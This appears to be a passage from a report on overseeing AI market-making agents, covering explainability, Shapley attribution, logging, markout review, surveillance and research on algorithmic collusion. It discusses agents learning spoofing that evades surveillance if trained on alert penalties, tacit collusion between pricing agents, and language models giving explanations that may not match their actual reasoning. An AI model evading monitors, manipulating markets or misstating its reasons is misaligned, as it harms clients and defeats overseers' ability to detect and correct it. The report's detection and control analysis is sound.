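A firm can learn a lot about an agent from its outputs alone, which narrows the disagreement with ESMA. Suppose an agent starts to quote wider spreads on Friday afternoons, at 2.10 instead of 1.69. Monitoring shows that the spread has changed and is still inside the mandate's range. With that information alone, the firm can't tell a regulator how AI affected the decision. If it reruns the agent on Friday's data and changes one input at a time, it may find that the agent is responding to fewer customer orders. Compliance staff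 can understand and question that explanation without anyone having to interpret the network's internal calculations.

It is still disputed whether a firm may use an agent whose behaviour it can't describe even after such experiments. FMSB would allow it if the controls were strong enough, but using such an agent would be hard to defend on ESMA's reading of Article 2.

### Building the spread from named parts

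One way to avoid the problem is to choose a pricing rule that makes each price easy to explain. The firm decides which considerations may affect the spread, writes a rule for each one, and adds up the results. The figures below are for a hypothetical dealer with five units of inventory in a market with a volatility of 2.

| Part | Rule | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Fees and hedging costs for buying and reselling one unit | 0.30 |
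| Volatility | 0.1 × σ² | 0.40 |
| Inventory | 0.04 for each unit held | 0.20 |
| Informed trading | Average recent loss to better-informed customers, from markouts | 0.50 |
| Client tier | 0.10 for the best tier, 0.40 for the next | 0.10 |
| Total spread | | 1.50 |

If the dealer centres its quotes on a mid of 100, it bids 99.25 and asks 100.75. The software adds the five amounts to get the spread and saves them with each quote, so the breakdown is exact and takes almost no extra work to produce. If volatility rises to 3, its part grows from 0.40 to 0.90 and the spread widens from 1.50 to 2.00. Without any inventory, the original spread would have been 1.30. A client sees a bid or an ask, not the spread, so the firm also has to record the skew and any limit that changed the final price.

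A simple sum leaves out how the parts affect each other. Five units of inventory are riskier in a volatile market than in a calm one, but this dealer adds 0.20 for them in both. The firm can add a part for the combination of volatility and inventory, or for any other pair. But five parts make ten pairs, and the list soon becomes as hard to follow as the model it was meant to replace.

The names of the parts can also mislead. Markouts reflect ordinary price moves as well, so a bad week can inflate the part labelled "informed trading" even if no customer was trading on better information. If a neural network estimates that part, one number in an otherwise transparent sum is opaque. ESMA's question about how AI affects the decision then applies to that number, and it is narrower because the firm can see how much of each quote depends on the network.

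Some firms may prefer to let a learning agent set the price and fit a sum of this kind to its quotes afterwards. The fitted sum is a separate model that approximates the agent. If the sum gives 1.60 when the agent quoted 2.00, the remaining 0.40 is unexplained. Such gaps are likely to be largest in unusual conditions, which are also when people ask for explanations. Firms that use this method should report the gap along with the breakdown.

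### Shapley attribution

The other common method leaves the agent unchanged and divides the difference between today's quote and a reference quote among the agent's inputs. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns by cooperating, and treats each input as a player.

Suppose a learning agent quotes a spread of 1.70 when volatility is ordinary and it holds no inventory. Today volatility is high, the agent holds five units, and it quotes 2.70. To explain the extra 1.00, the firm reruns the agent twice from the ordinary case. The spread rises by 0.40 when only volatility is changed to today's level, and by 0.20 when only inventory is. These add up to 0.60, so the other 0.40 appears only when both change together.

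The credit that each input gets depends on which one changes first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average.

| Order of the changes | Added by volatility | Added by inventory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility, then inventory | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Inventory, then volatility | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

For n inputs, the share of input i is:

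φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the quote when the inputs in S have today's values and the rest keep their reference values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i does. With two inputs, it is always one half.

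Under Shapley's rule, the inputs' shares always add up to the total, an input that never affects the quote gets zero, and two inputs with identical effects get equal shares. If the firm also requires that, when two models are added together, each input's share equals the sum of its shares in the two models, Shapley's rule is the only one that qualifies, which is a good reason to prefer it to a rule the firm invents itself.

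The method splits the joint effect of 0.4 equally by convention, giving 0.2 to each input. A firm could instead split it in proportion to the separate effects, for totals of about 0.67 for volatility and 0.33 for inventory. It could also leave the joint effect undivided and report 0.4 for volatility, 0.2 for inventory and 0.4 for the combination. This last version is longer but gives a risk manager more information, because it shows that the agent treats the combination as an additional danger.

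The shares also don't predict how the spread will change when an input changes. A second agent might simply add 0.6 for today's volatility and 0.4 for today's inventory. It would quote the same 2.70 as the first agent and have the same Shapley shares. If the dealer then sold its inventory, the first agent's spread would fall by 0.6 and the second agent's by 0.4. If volatility returned to normal instead, the first would fall by 0.8 and the second by 0.6.

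The shares also don't show what events led to the price. Bad news may have made the market volatile and led customers to sell to the dealer, leaving it with five units. The attribution would still give 0.4 to inventory and nothing to the news, because the news was not an input.

### How stable and faithful are the shares?

An attribution is faithful if it matches how the agent works, and stable if it changes little with choices that shouldn't matter. The Avellaneda-Stoikov formula is useful for checking both because anyone can see how it works.

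When the faulty feed reported a volatility of 4 instead of 2, the formula set an ask price of 93.45 instead of 98.85 for a firm holding five units of inventory. The table shows the Shapley shares of the 93.45 quote for two reasonable reference points.

| Reference | Reference ask | Change to explain | Share of volatility | Share of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of 2, no inventory | 100.85 | −7.40 | −2.40 | −5.00 |
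| Volatility of 2, five units | 98.85 | −5.40 | −5.40 | 0 |

An investigator who used the first reference would see inventory as the main influence and might spend the morning checking the firm's position, which was correct. The second reference attributes the whole change to volatility, where the fault lies. The arithmetic is right in both rows, but the shares are answers to different questions, and readers can't tell which question was answered unless the report names the reference.

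The method is also harder to run on a larger agent, because each added input doubles the number of runs. Explaining one quote takes 32 runs with five inputs. The agent in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, which looks back over 40 observations, would need about a trillion if each observation counted as an input. Firms therefore sample from the possible orderings of the inputs, and the shares vary with the sample. In the two-input example, a single random ordering gives volatility a share of either 0.4 or 0.8, while the average over 100 random orderings is usually within 0.04 of the true share, 0.6.

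Sampling 1,000 orderings of 40 inputs takes about 40,000 model runs per quote. An agent that updates its prices ten times a second makes 288,000 quotes in an eight-hour day, so explaining all of them would take over 11 billion runs. It makes more sense to save what is needed to reproduce every quote and to explain only those that come close to a limit, trigger an alert or lead to a complaint.

The reruns may also give the agent inputs that can't occur in practice. If inventory moves by at most one unit at a time and has stood at five for a while, replacing a single past observation with zero gives the sequence 5, 0, 5. No such sequence appeared in the agent's training, so its response is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. Replacing whole stretches of history together reduces this risk, but the firm then learns only the combined effect of the observations in each stretch.

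In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that a broad family of attribution methods, including Shapley's, can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions about models as flexible as neural networks, such as how the output responds to a small change in an input. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does in practice, let alone for quoting agents. They also found that once someone states the question precisely, rerunning the model can give a better answer.

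A trading firm can often easily rerun its pricing agent with a different input. If a risk manager wants to know whether the agent would still have asked 93.45 with the correct volatility, the firm can enter a volatility of 2 and see that the ask becomes 98.85. This requires no convention for dividing credit among the inputs. Shapley shares are more useful for finding which of many quotes are worth rerunning.

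### When a client asks why

Of FMSB's three case studies, the third is the hardest test of its preference for output monitoring. In it, a firm uses a language model to help price clients' requests for quotes. When a request arrives, the system searches the firm's notes on the client, including e-mails and phone calls, as well as servicing records and past trades. It then sends a short summary to the sales trader or, in some cases, sends its findings directly to the pricing engine. In FMSB's example, the system finds that the client has traded much less over the past two months and missed agreed targets. It recommends moving the client to a worse pricing tier, and the spread changes before the firm sends the quote.

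At the hypothetical dealer above, the move would raise the client-tier part from 0.10 to 0.40 and the spread from 1.50 to 1.80, so the client would buy at 100.90 instead of 100.75. No price collar would stop that quote, and it is well inside the mandate's range. The change would look like a success to anyone monitoring the firm's profits, because the client would pay more for every trade.

If a client asks why its price changed, the breakdown of the spread may show that the client's tier changed, but output monitoring can't explain why the tier changed. FMSB accepts that the firm may find it hard to explain the decision or demonstrate fairness, and that similar clients in different regions could get different prices for no clear reason. It proposes testing for bias during validation and having staff who understand the tool's limits. Comparing many clients' prices can show that a group is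 paying too much, but not whether the firm treated a particular client correctly.

Asking a language model for its reasons does not reliably show how it reached a recommendation, because it generates the explanation as it generates any other text, and a plausible explanation may not match the actual process. The explanation might cite a fall in trading when an angry e-mail from the client had more influence, or when a search had retrieved another client's record.

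The firm can test the stated reason. Suppose it reruns the request 20 times and the system recommends the worse tier in 18 of them. It then removes every record of the fall in trading, including e-mails that mention it, and runs the request another 20 times. If the system still recommends the worse tier in 17, something else in the file is enough to produce the recommendation. The removal has to be complete, or the model may pick up the fall from a document that was missed. The firm also needs to have saved the records as they stood on the day of the original request.

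A better design would make most of this unnecessary. The model could find the relevant facts and link each one to its source, and a fixed rule could then set the client's tier. If the rule moves a client down a tier when its trading falls by more than half for two months, staff can check the trading figures and give the client a reason that is true whatever happened inside the model. The firm would lose some flexibility, since a fixed rule can't take account of a subtle remark in a phone call, but a remark the firm would be embarrassed to quote to the client is probably a poor basis for its price.

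Output monitoring is therefore enough to catch a visibly wrong price, such as an ask of 93.45. But the client's complaint is about a price that looks normal, and judging whether it was fair requires knowing the reason for it. Few clients will ask, so the firm can wait to write a justification until one does, as long as it keeps the records it would need.

### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act deals with explanations more directly than Article 2 of RTS 6, but it does not cover an ordinary quoting agent. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, and ESMA's briefing states that algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use.

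Some quoting software isn't an AI system under the Act. The Act's recitals, which FMSB quotes, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. That would presumably exclude software that uses the Avellaneda-Stoikov formula with hand-set parameters, or that adds up named parts of a price using fixed rules. A reinforcement-learning agent would probably count as an AI system.

The closest entry on the high-risk list covers software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, but not companies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) exclude systems that only set prices, even if they use data from a credit assessment, but include systems that combine the assessment with credit pricing. The entry also concerns access to essential services, and the draft does not count buying securities, margin trading or access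 to complex financial instruments as essential services.

The client in FMSB's case study would fall outside this entry because it is an institution, the system assesses how much the client trades rather than whether it can pay, and trading is not an essential service as the Commission uses the term. Under the draft, however, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for both essential and non-essential services. The entry would therefore cover a single system that a bank used to assess individuals for both margin trading and ordinary loans.

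The amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July and postponed the main duties for uses on this list to 2 December 2027. It did not add trading to the list, though the annual review that ESMA mentions could still do so.

The Act's transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with individuals so that they know they are dealing with AI. This duty would not normally apply to prices streamed from one firm's computers to another's, but it might apply to a chatbot that negotiated with a client's trader, even if the client were a large fund. The trader would learn that the price came from a machine, but the duty would not require the dealer to explain why it was 100.90.

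## What can post-trade review catch that live controls miss?

A dealer may be able to explain an ask of 100.90 without knowing whether it was a good price. That depends on where the market went next, what similar clients paid, and what else the agent was doing at the time. A gateway that checks each quote as it leaves the firm has little of this information. Post-trade review has much more, but the client has already dealt by then, so the review's value depends on how quickly the firm spots a pattern and acts.

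### From minutes to months

| When | What the firm checks | What it may find |
|---|---|---|
| Within the day | Trades and positions against outside records | Missing or duplicated trades, too much exposure |
| Daily or weekly | Spreads and markouts, by agent version and client group | An agent that loses money or overcharges inside its limits |
| By the next trading day | Patterns of orders and cancellations | Signs of manipulation |
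| Quarterly or yearly | The agent's whole record against its mandate | Slow changes, and profits from sources nobody intended |

Article 17 of the European Commission's RTS 6, which covers checks during the day, requires a firm to monitor its market and credit risk continuously. The firm must also be able to calculate its own exposure, and that of each trader and client, in real time. The firm's total exposure matters because three agents that each stay within a limit of five units can leave the firm holding fifteen. For derivatives, the firm also needs limits on its long, short and overall strategy positions. If one of these controls triggers, the firm must act, as it must after a real-time alert.

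Article 13 governs conduct surveillance. It requires an automated system that covers all the firm's orders and can replay them. The system must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual.

Neither article mentions markouts or asks whether clients paid similar prices. RTS 6 therefore leaves most of the pricing review to the firm.

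### What a firm has to log

RTS 6 requires firms that use high-frequency techniques to record each order immediately after sending it and to keep the record for five years. The required fields, listed in Annex II, describe the order in detail but leave out most of what a reviewer needs to reconstruct how the price was calculated. The table compares these fields with a fuller log for a sale at 100.05.

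| What to log | For the sale at 100.05 | In Annex II? |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence of every message | Quote sent, changed, filled | Yes |
| The algorithm responsible | The agent's code | Yes |
| Price, size and order type | Ask of 100.05 for one unit | Yes |
| Market data as the agent received it | Mid of 100.00, its source and arrival time | No |
| The agent's own state | Inventory, recent observations, any random numbers | No |
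| Exact version and settings | Version 1.0, γ of 0.1 | No |
| The quote before and after each limit | 100.05 both times | No |
| Quotes that the firm's own gateway blocked | None | No |
| The client's pricing tier | Best tier | No |

The 288,000 quotes that a fast agent makes in a day take up about 144 megabytes at 500 bytes each, or 180 gigabytes over five years, so storage limits don't justify keeping an incomplete log. A language-model agent needs more space because the firm must also save the text the agent read.

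ESMA wants supervisors to be able to link disorderly or abusive trading to a particular strategy, which is difficult when several algorithms run at once. The algorithm's identifying code in Annex II helps. But if the agent retrains every night under the same code, the firm also needs the version number to tell which version sent the order.

### Splitting the spread on one trade

Suppose the dealer sells a unit at 100.05 when the mid is 100.00, and thirty seconds later the mid is 100.04. The client paid 0.05 more than the mid. This is the effective half-spread, the price the client actually paid for trading immediately. The market then moved 0.04 against the dealer, which is the price impact. The remaining 0.01 is the realised half-spread:

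0.05 = 0.04 + 0.01

In general, with p for the price of the trade, m for the mid at that moment, and m′ for the mid a set time later, a sale by the dealer gives:

- effective half-spread = p − m
- price impact = m′ − m
- realised half-spread = p − m′

When the dealer buys, all three signs reverse. The effective and realised spreads are twice their half-spreads, here 0.10 and 0.02. The dealer's markout is the realised half-spread times the number of units traded, or 0.01 for one unit.

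A reviewer can learn almost nothing about the agent from a single markout. At the worked example's volatility of 2 a session, the mid typically moves about 0.065 in thirty seconds, more than six times what the dealer earned. The average over 500 separate trades has a standard error of about 0.003, which is small enough to be useful.

The timing has to be precise too. The mid typically moves by 0.008 in half a second, so a clock error of that length can shift the measured half-spread by almost as much as the dealer earned on the trade. As with a loss limit, the mid has to come from a feed the agent doesn't use.

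If the dealer hedges a sale to a client by buying elsewhere, its own purchase may raise the mid, and reviewers will mistake that price impact for a sign that the client knew something. Logging the hedges lets them check.

### A mispricing agent inside its limits

Suppose the agent retrains overnight and starts to react a little too slowly. It still sells 500 units a day at 0.05 above the mid, but the average price impact rises from 0.04 to 0.07. The realised half-spread falls from 0.01 to −0.02, so a daily gain of 5 becomes a daily loss of 10.

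No live control is triggered, because every quote is well inside the price collar, the spread is unchanged, and the daily loss of 10 is below the stop of 20 in the agent's mandate. But the average markout has fallen by about ten standard errors, so a reviewer who compares agent versions would see the problem after one day. In a bond with the same volatility but only 20 trades a week, the reviewer would need about two weeks to see a fall of three standard errors.

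Measuring the markout at several horizons can also suggest the cause. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Average markout after | 1 second | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trading | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The agent's quotes are out of date | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Clients have become better informed | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

If the loss appears within one second of the trade, faster traders are probably trading at outdated prices, and the remedy is to update prices faster. A loss that builds over minutes suggests that clients have better forecasts, and the agent may need to charge them more. The five-minute figures are the least certain because random price movement is about three times as large over five minutes as over thirty seconds.

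Reviewers can also use the same records to check whether, over a quarter, the agent earns its money in the way its mandate intends. Suppose it made 1,000, with 200 from realised half-spreads at thirty seconds and 800 from price moves on positions it held for longer. The agent may be good at forecasting, or it may have been lucky. People rarely investigate a profit, so the review should include this comparison even in a good quarter.

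A rising markout deserves as much attention as a falling one, since the agent may simply have started to overcharge.

### Comparing what similar clients pay

The firm can look for the unequal prices that FMSB warns about by comparing effective half-spreads on trades in the same asset that were similar in size, time and volatility. Splitting the spread into its components then helps show whether there is a reason for any difference.

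| | Group A | Group B, unexplained | Group B, explained by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective half-spread | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Price impact | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Realised half-spread | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.020 |

In the middle column, group B pays 0.015 more even though it costs the dealer no more to trade with, so someone has to find another reason for the difference or correct the price. In the last column, the extra charge only covers the dealer's losses from group B's better-informed trading.

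The firm will usually discover that prices differ well before it knows why. Calculating the effective half-spread needs only the mid at the time of the trade, so 200 trades in each group are usually plenty to detect a difference. Price impact also includes the random price move over the next thirty seconds, so with the same number of trades, a difference of 0.015 is only about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

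Reviewing only completed trades also makes pricing look better than it was if the agent quoted some clients so badly that they dealt elsewhere. The firm should include quotes that clients turned down. It should also compare each client with its group rather than with every other client. With 200 clients there are 19,900 pairs, and a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag nearly a thousand of them by chance.

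### Manipulation that an agent might learn

A firm relies mainly on surveillance to catch an agent that has learned to spoof. Article 13 requires the firm to look for potential manipulation in everything it trades, including what its clients trade through its systems. The EU's market abuse law covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, so a firm can't defend itself by saying that nobody chose the strategy.

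Reviewers can look for spoofing by checking when a market maker cancels its orders. A high cancellation rate does not help, because an agent that posts 288,000 quotes and trades 80 times innocently cancels or replaces more than 99.9 per cent of them. Suppose the agent withdraws a large sell order within a second of 60 per cent of its purchases, but in only 5 per cent of randomly chosen seconds. That pattern could indicate spoofing, but an ordinary market maker also adjusts its quotes after a trade, so the reviewer then has to check whether the sell orders moved the price and whether the agent bought at a lower price as a result. The reviewer can do this with the replay that RTS 6 requires.

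An agent could also spread its orders across markets, posting misleading orders in a futures contract to profit in the related shares, and its activity in each market would look normal by itself. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to check any suspicious trading against their other activity. A firm with several agents should also look for trades between them, which can give a false impression of demand. Annex II includes a field for whether an order carried protection against such trades.

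Surveillance is a more reliable check if the firm never uses surveillance alerts to train the agent. Adding a penalty for every alert to the agent's reward would teach it to avoid alerts, and one way to do so is to find a form of spoofing that the system misses.

In its 2025 review of ten firms, the FCA found that many had built their own surveillance systems and all regularly reviewed the risk assessments that set the systems' scope. Many had tailored the systems to their own trading, and some systems covered several asset classes and venues. In some cases, staff rechecked a random sample of closed alerts, which is one of the few ways to learn how often the first reviewer is wrong.

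The weaknesses were mostly about resources. Some firms had not invested enough in surveillance to keep pace with their trading. Others had no formal procedure for investigating alerts, so cases stayed open longer, and at some firms a few people handled a very large number of cases. A learning agent would make this worse because each retraining can change which patterns are normal and set off new false alarms. RTS 6 requires a yearly review of the system's settings, including its rates of false and missed alerts, which is too infrequent for an agent that retrains every week.

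### Trading that surveillance never saw

Even a well-designed alert can't flag trades that are missing from its data. In March 2024, the OCC fined JPMorgan Chase US$250 million and the Federal Reserve fined it about US$98 million over its trade surveillance. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. In May, the CFTC fined the bank's securities business US$200 million, also over gaps in surveillance.

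JPMorgan said it had found the missing data itself and that its review had not identified employee misconduct or harm to clients. The case is therefore evidence of incomplete coverage rather than undetected manipulation, and learning agents were not central to it. A lack of alerts can mean either that trading is clean or that a data feed is missing, and the case shows that a very large bank can fail to notice for years that its surveillance is incomplete.

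A simple safeguard is to compare message counts. If a venue recorded 10 million messages from the firm and the surveillance system read 9 million, the firm has to find the other million before relying on the absence of alerts. The firm can also insert an artificial spoofing pattern into a copy of each venue's data and check that an alert appears.

### Dealers that never learn to undercut

Collusion is harder to find than spoofing because one firm's data shows only that firm's side of it. Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to, is the leading concern about learning agents according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets set prices. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) defines it as requiring both prices above the competitive level and a way of punishing anyone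 who undercuts. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing algorithms can learn both in a simulated goods market.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) tested whether algorithmic market makers would also learn to overcharge. In the basic experiment, two algorithms compete to sell one share to each of a million clients, one after another. Each share turns out to be worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability, and the client is more likely to buy when it is worth 4. The client buys at the lower price if that price is below what the share is worth to them, and the algorithms split the sale if their prices tie.

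Each dealer uses Q-learning. The dealer keeps an estimate of the profit from each of 139 possible prices and normally quotes the price with the highest estimate. After each client, it updates the estimate for the price it quoted, giving 99 per cent weight to the old estimate and 1 per cent to the latest profit. Sometimes it quotes a random price instead, about 12,500 times in all, and less often as time goes on.

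Colliard and colleagues ran an experiment 1,000 times in which algorithms priced a share worth 2 on average. A competitive dealer would charge about 2.68, just enough to cover its losses to better-informed clients. The algorithms settled at an average price of 4.97 and ended above the competitive price in every run.

Either dealer could have earned more by undercutting the other. If both charge 5, each expects to earn 0.30 per client, but a dealer that cut its price to 4.90 would expect 0.59. The dealers don't learn this because the results are noisy. At 4.90, the client walks away about 70 per cent of the time and the dealer earns nothing. Each price gets only about 90 random trials, most of them early on, while the rival's price is still changing. As prices fall, the gain from undercutting shrinks relative to the noise, and the dealers stop experimenting before they reach the competitive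 price.

The model's formulas also show how this would look in a post-trade review, with the share's final value in place of the later mid.

| Price both dealers charge | Effective half-spread | Price impact | Realised half-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.80, the highest competitive price on the grid | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 2.10 |

A reviewer at either firm would see an agent that copes well with informed clients and makes an excellent profit.

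Some other results contradict the usual theory. Dealers charged a smaller markup when clients were better informed, because the dealers' profits were then less noisy. Adding dealers brought prices closer to the competitive level, although in the standard model two are enough to reach it. A very small minimum price step could widen spreads, because the algorithms had more prices to try and tried each one fewer times.

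Colliard and colleagues also let the dealers' owners choose how much their algorithms experiment. The owners had no reason to choose more experimentation than in the study's basic setup. Experimenting costs money, and when one dealer's algorithm learns to undercut, its rival's eventually learns to do the same in response, which leaves both dealers worse off.

### The same result with neural networks

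Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, used neural networks in a setting closer to real quoting. Two dealers continuously quote bids and asks, and pay a cost for holding inventory. Each sees only its own inventory, quotes and profits. Cont and Xiong trained the networks on 250,000 client requests and repeated the experiment 100 times.

On average the dealers learned to skew their quotes sensibly as their inventory changed, but they charged more than the competitive level whatever their inventory. Quotes were lower with three, five or ten dealers than with two, though still mostly above the competitive level. Training with ten dealers was probably too short, because their rewards were still negative most of the time.

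At most inventory levels, the two dealers quoted higher than an approximate collusive benchmark, the quotes that would be best for both if they cooperated. Successful colluders would have no reason to quote higher than that. Cont and Xiong set each network to quote like a monopolist before training, so the high quotes may partly be left over from that starting point.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied informed investors instead of market makers. Their investors used Q-learning in a version of the Kyle model, in which traders with private information hide their orders among those of uninformed traders. The investors learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which raised their profits and made prices less informative and markets less liquid. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes two ways this happened. Where prices were not too efficient and the information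 gap was not too large, the investors learned to threaten punishment. In other cases, they shared a learning bias, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", and this persisted even in efficient markets.

### Is it collusion?

Colliard and colleagues say that their result is not tacit collusion. Their algorithms can't take past prices into account, so they can't punish a rival for undercutting. Cont and Xiong's trained dealers can't either, because each dealer's quotes depend only on its own inventory. Cont and Xiong still call the outcome tacit collusion, because they define the term by the level of prices.

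A price of 4.97 costs clients the same whether the agents punish undercutting or have only failed to learn, but the remedy differs. If they punish undercutting, a regulator might want to limit what they can observe or remember. That would change nothing if they have only failed to learn, but more experimentation or more competitors would help. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) similarly warns that rules designed for human collusion may not address the problem when learning algorithms set the prices.

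*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found some simulated cases in which high prices supported a finding of tacit collusion and others in which they did not necessarily support one. It concludes that no single test is enough. Those enforcing competition law usually look for communication between firms, but these dealers do not communicate.

### How far the simulations carry over

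Critics object that Q-learning is much simpler than the agents a trading firm would use. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the earlier research, found that lawyers often assumed algorithms would collude easily, while economists and computer scientists replied that the outcome may depend heavily on details of the algorithm. The evidence since then is mixed. Colliard and colleagues still got high prices when they varied the learning and experimentation rates, and prices still differed from the competitive level when the algorithm never stopped experimenting. Cont and Xiong cite work by Han in which letting an algorithm relearn from stored experience brought prices closer to competitive, but also work by Hettich in which a neural-network version of Q-learning became collusive much faster.

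Agents built on language models may behave differently from older ones. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes a 2025 experiment that tested them in simulated auctions. Sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, the tendency to collude varied by model, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed the agents' behavior. Agents that can send messages can leave the same kind of evidence as human colluders, so a firm should log those messages.

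Another common objection is that the algorithms need long training. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) replies that dealers trade so often that their algorithms may learn much faster than those of online shops, but this depends on the market. A currency dealer with ten requests a second would receive a million in about 28 hours, while a bond dealer with 20 a day would need 200 years. Slow learning also does not always protect clients. In the experiment by Colliard and colleagues, prices started high and fell as the algorithms learned, so stopping earlier would have left clients paying more. The objection is stronger for collusion by punishment, which agents first have to discover.

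The simulated markets are also very simple. Colliard and colleagues leave out inventory, and Cont and Xiong leave out informed clients. In both, every dealer is learning at the same time. A real market also includes people and fixed pricing formulas, and a single competitor could take most of the business from two overpriced agents by undercutting them.

Field evidence is thin. Colliard and colleagues point to a 2019 study by Brogaard and Garriott, who found that Canadian shares became cheaper to trade as more high-frequency market makers entered. This fits the simulations better than the theory that two dealers are enough, but it has other possible explanations, and nobody showed that those market makers used learning agents. Outside finance, Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software.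 They had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices. None of this shows that learning agents have raised spreads in a securities or currency market, though it makes the possibility worth checking.

### Who could detect it?

A firm can test whether its own agent is failing to undercut by quoting slightly lower prices to a random share of clients and comparing the profits. In the experiment by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, about 165 requests at each of two prices, 5.00 and 4.90, would give the firm an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, as long as the rival kept its price at 5.00. If profit rises and stays higher, the agent had not learned to undercut. If profit rises and then drops because rivals cut their prices too, the firm can't tell whether they are punishing it or just competing.

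The larger problem is that the firm has little to gain from testing. The test may reveal a short-term profit, but it also risks starting a price war that leaves the firm worse off. Compliance staff could insist on the test, but they would be asking the firm to fix something that makes money. The firm also cannot safely discuss its pricing with rivals, since sharing pricing plans could itself break competition law.

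A trading venue sees every member's orders and can check how they respond to one another. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* notes that punishment is hard to recognise when competitors' actions are unobservable, but the venue largely avoids this problem. It could look at what happens to other dealers' spreads when one agent goes offline or a new one arrives. It could also look for prices that rise quickly when informed trading becomes more costly but do not fall when it becomes cheaper, which Colliard and colleagues describe as a footprint of their algorithms. Neither sign would be proof, and human sellers also tend to raise prices faster than they cut them.

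A venue may be reluctant to accuse the members who pay its fees, and it cannot see the prices that a currency dealer streams directly to clients. Large clients fill part of this gap. A fund that asks five dealers for a price can compare their quotes and notice if the spreads widen together and never return to their old level.

Only a regulator can both combine data from several venues and demand the firms' logs. It still needs an estimate of the competitive price. In the simulations that price comes from a formula, but in a real market it depends on each dealer's costs and on how much its clients know. A regulator would have to estimate it from markouts, and the estimate would be open to dispute.

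A more direct approach, which no firm could take alone, would be for the regulator to run the firms' agents together in a simulated market, force one to cut its price, and watch how the other responds. If the second agent prices very low for a while and then both return to the old level, that looks like punishment for the cut. If it barely responds, it has probably just not learned to compete.
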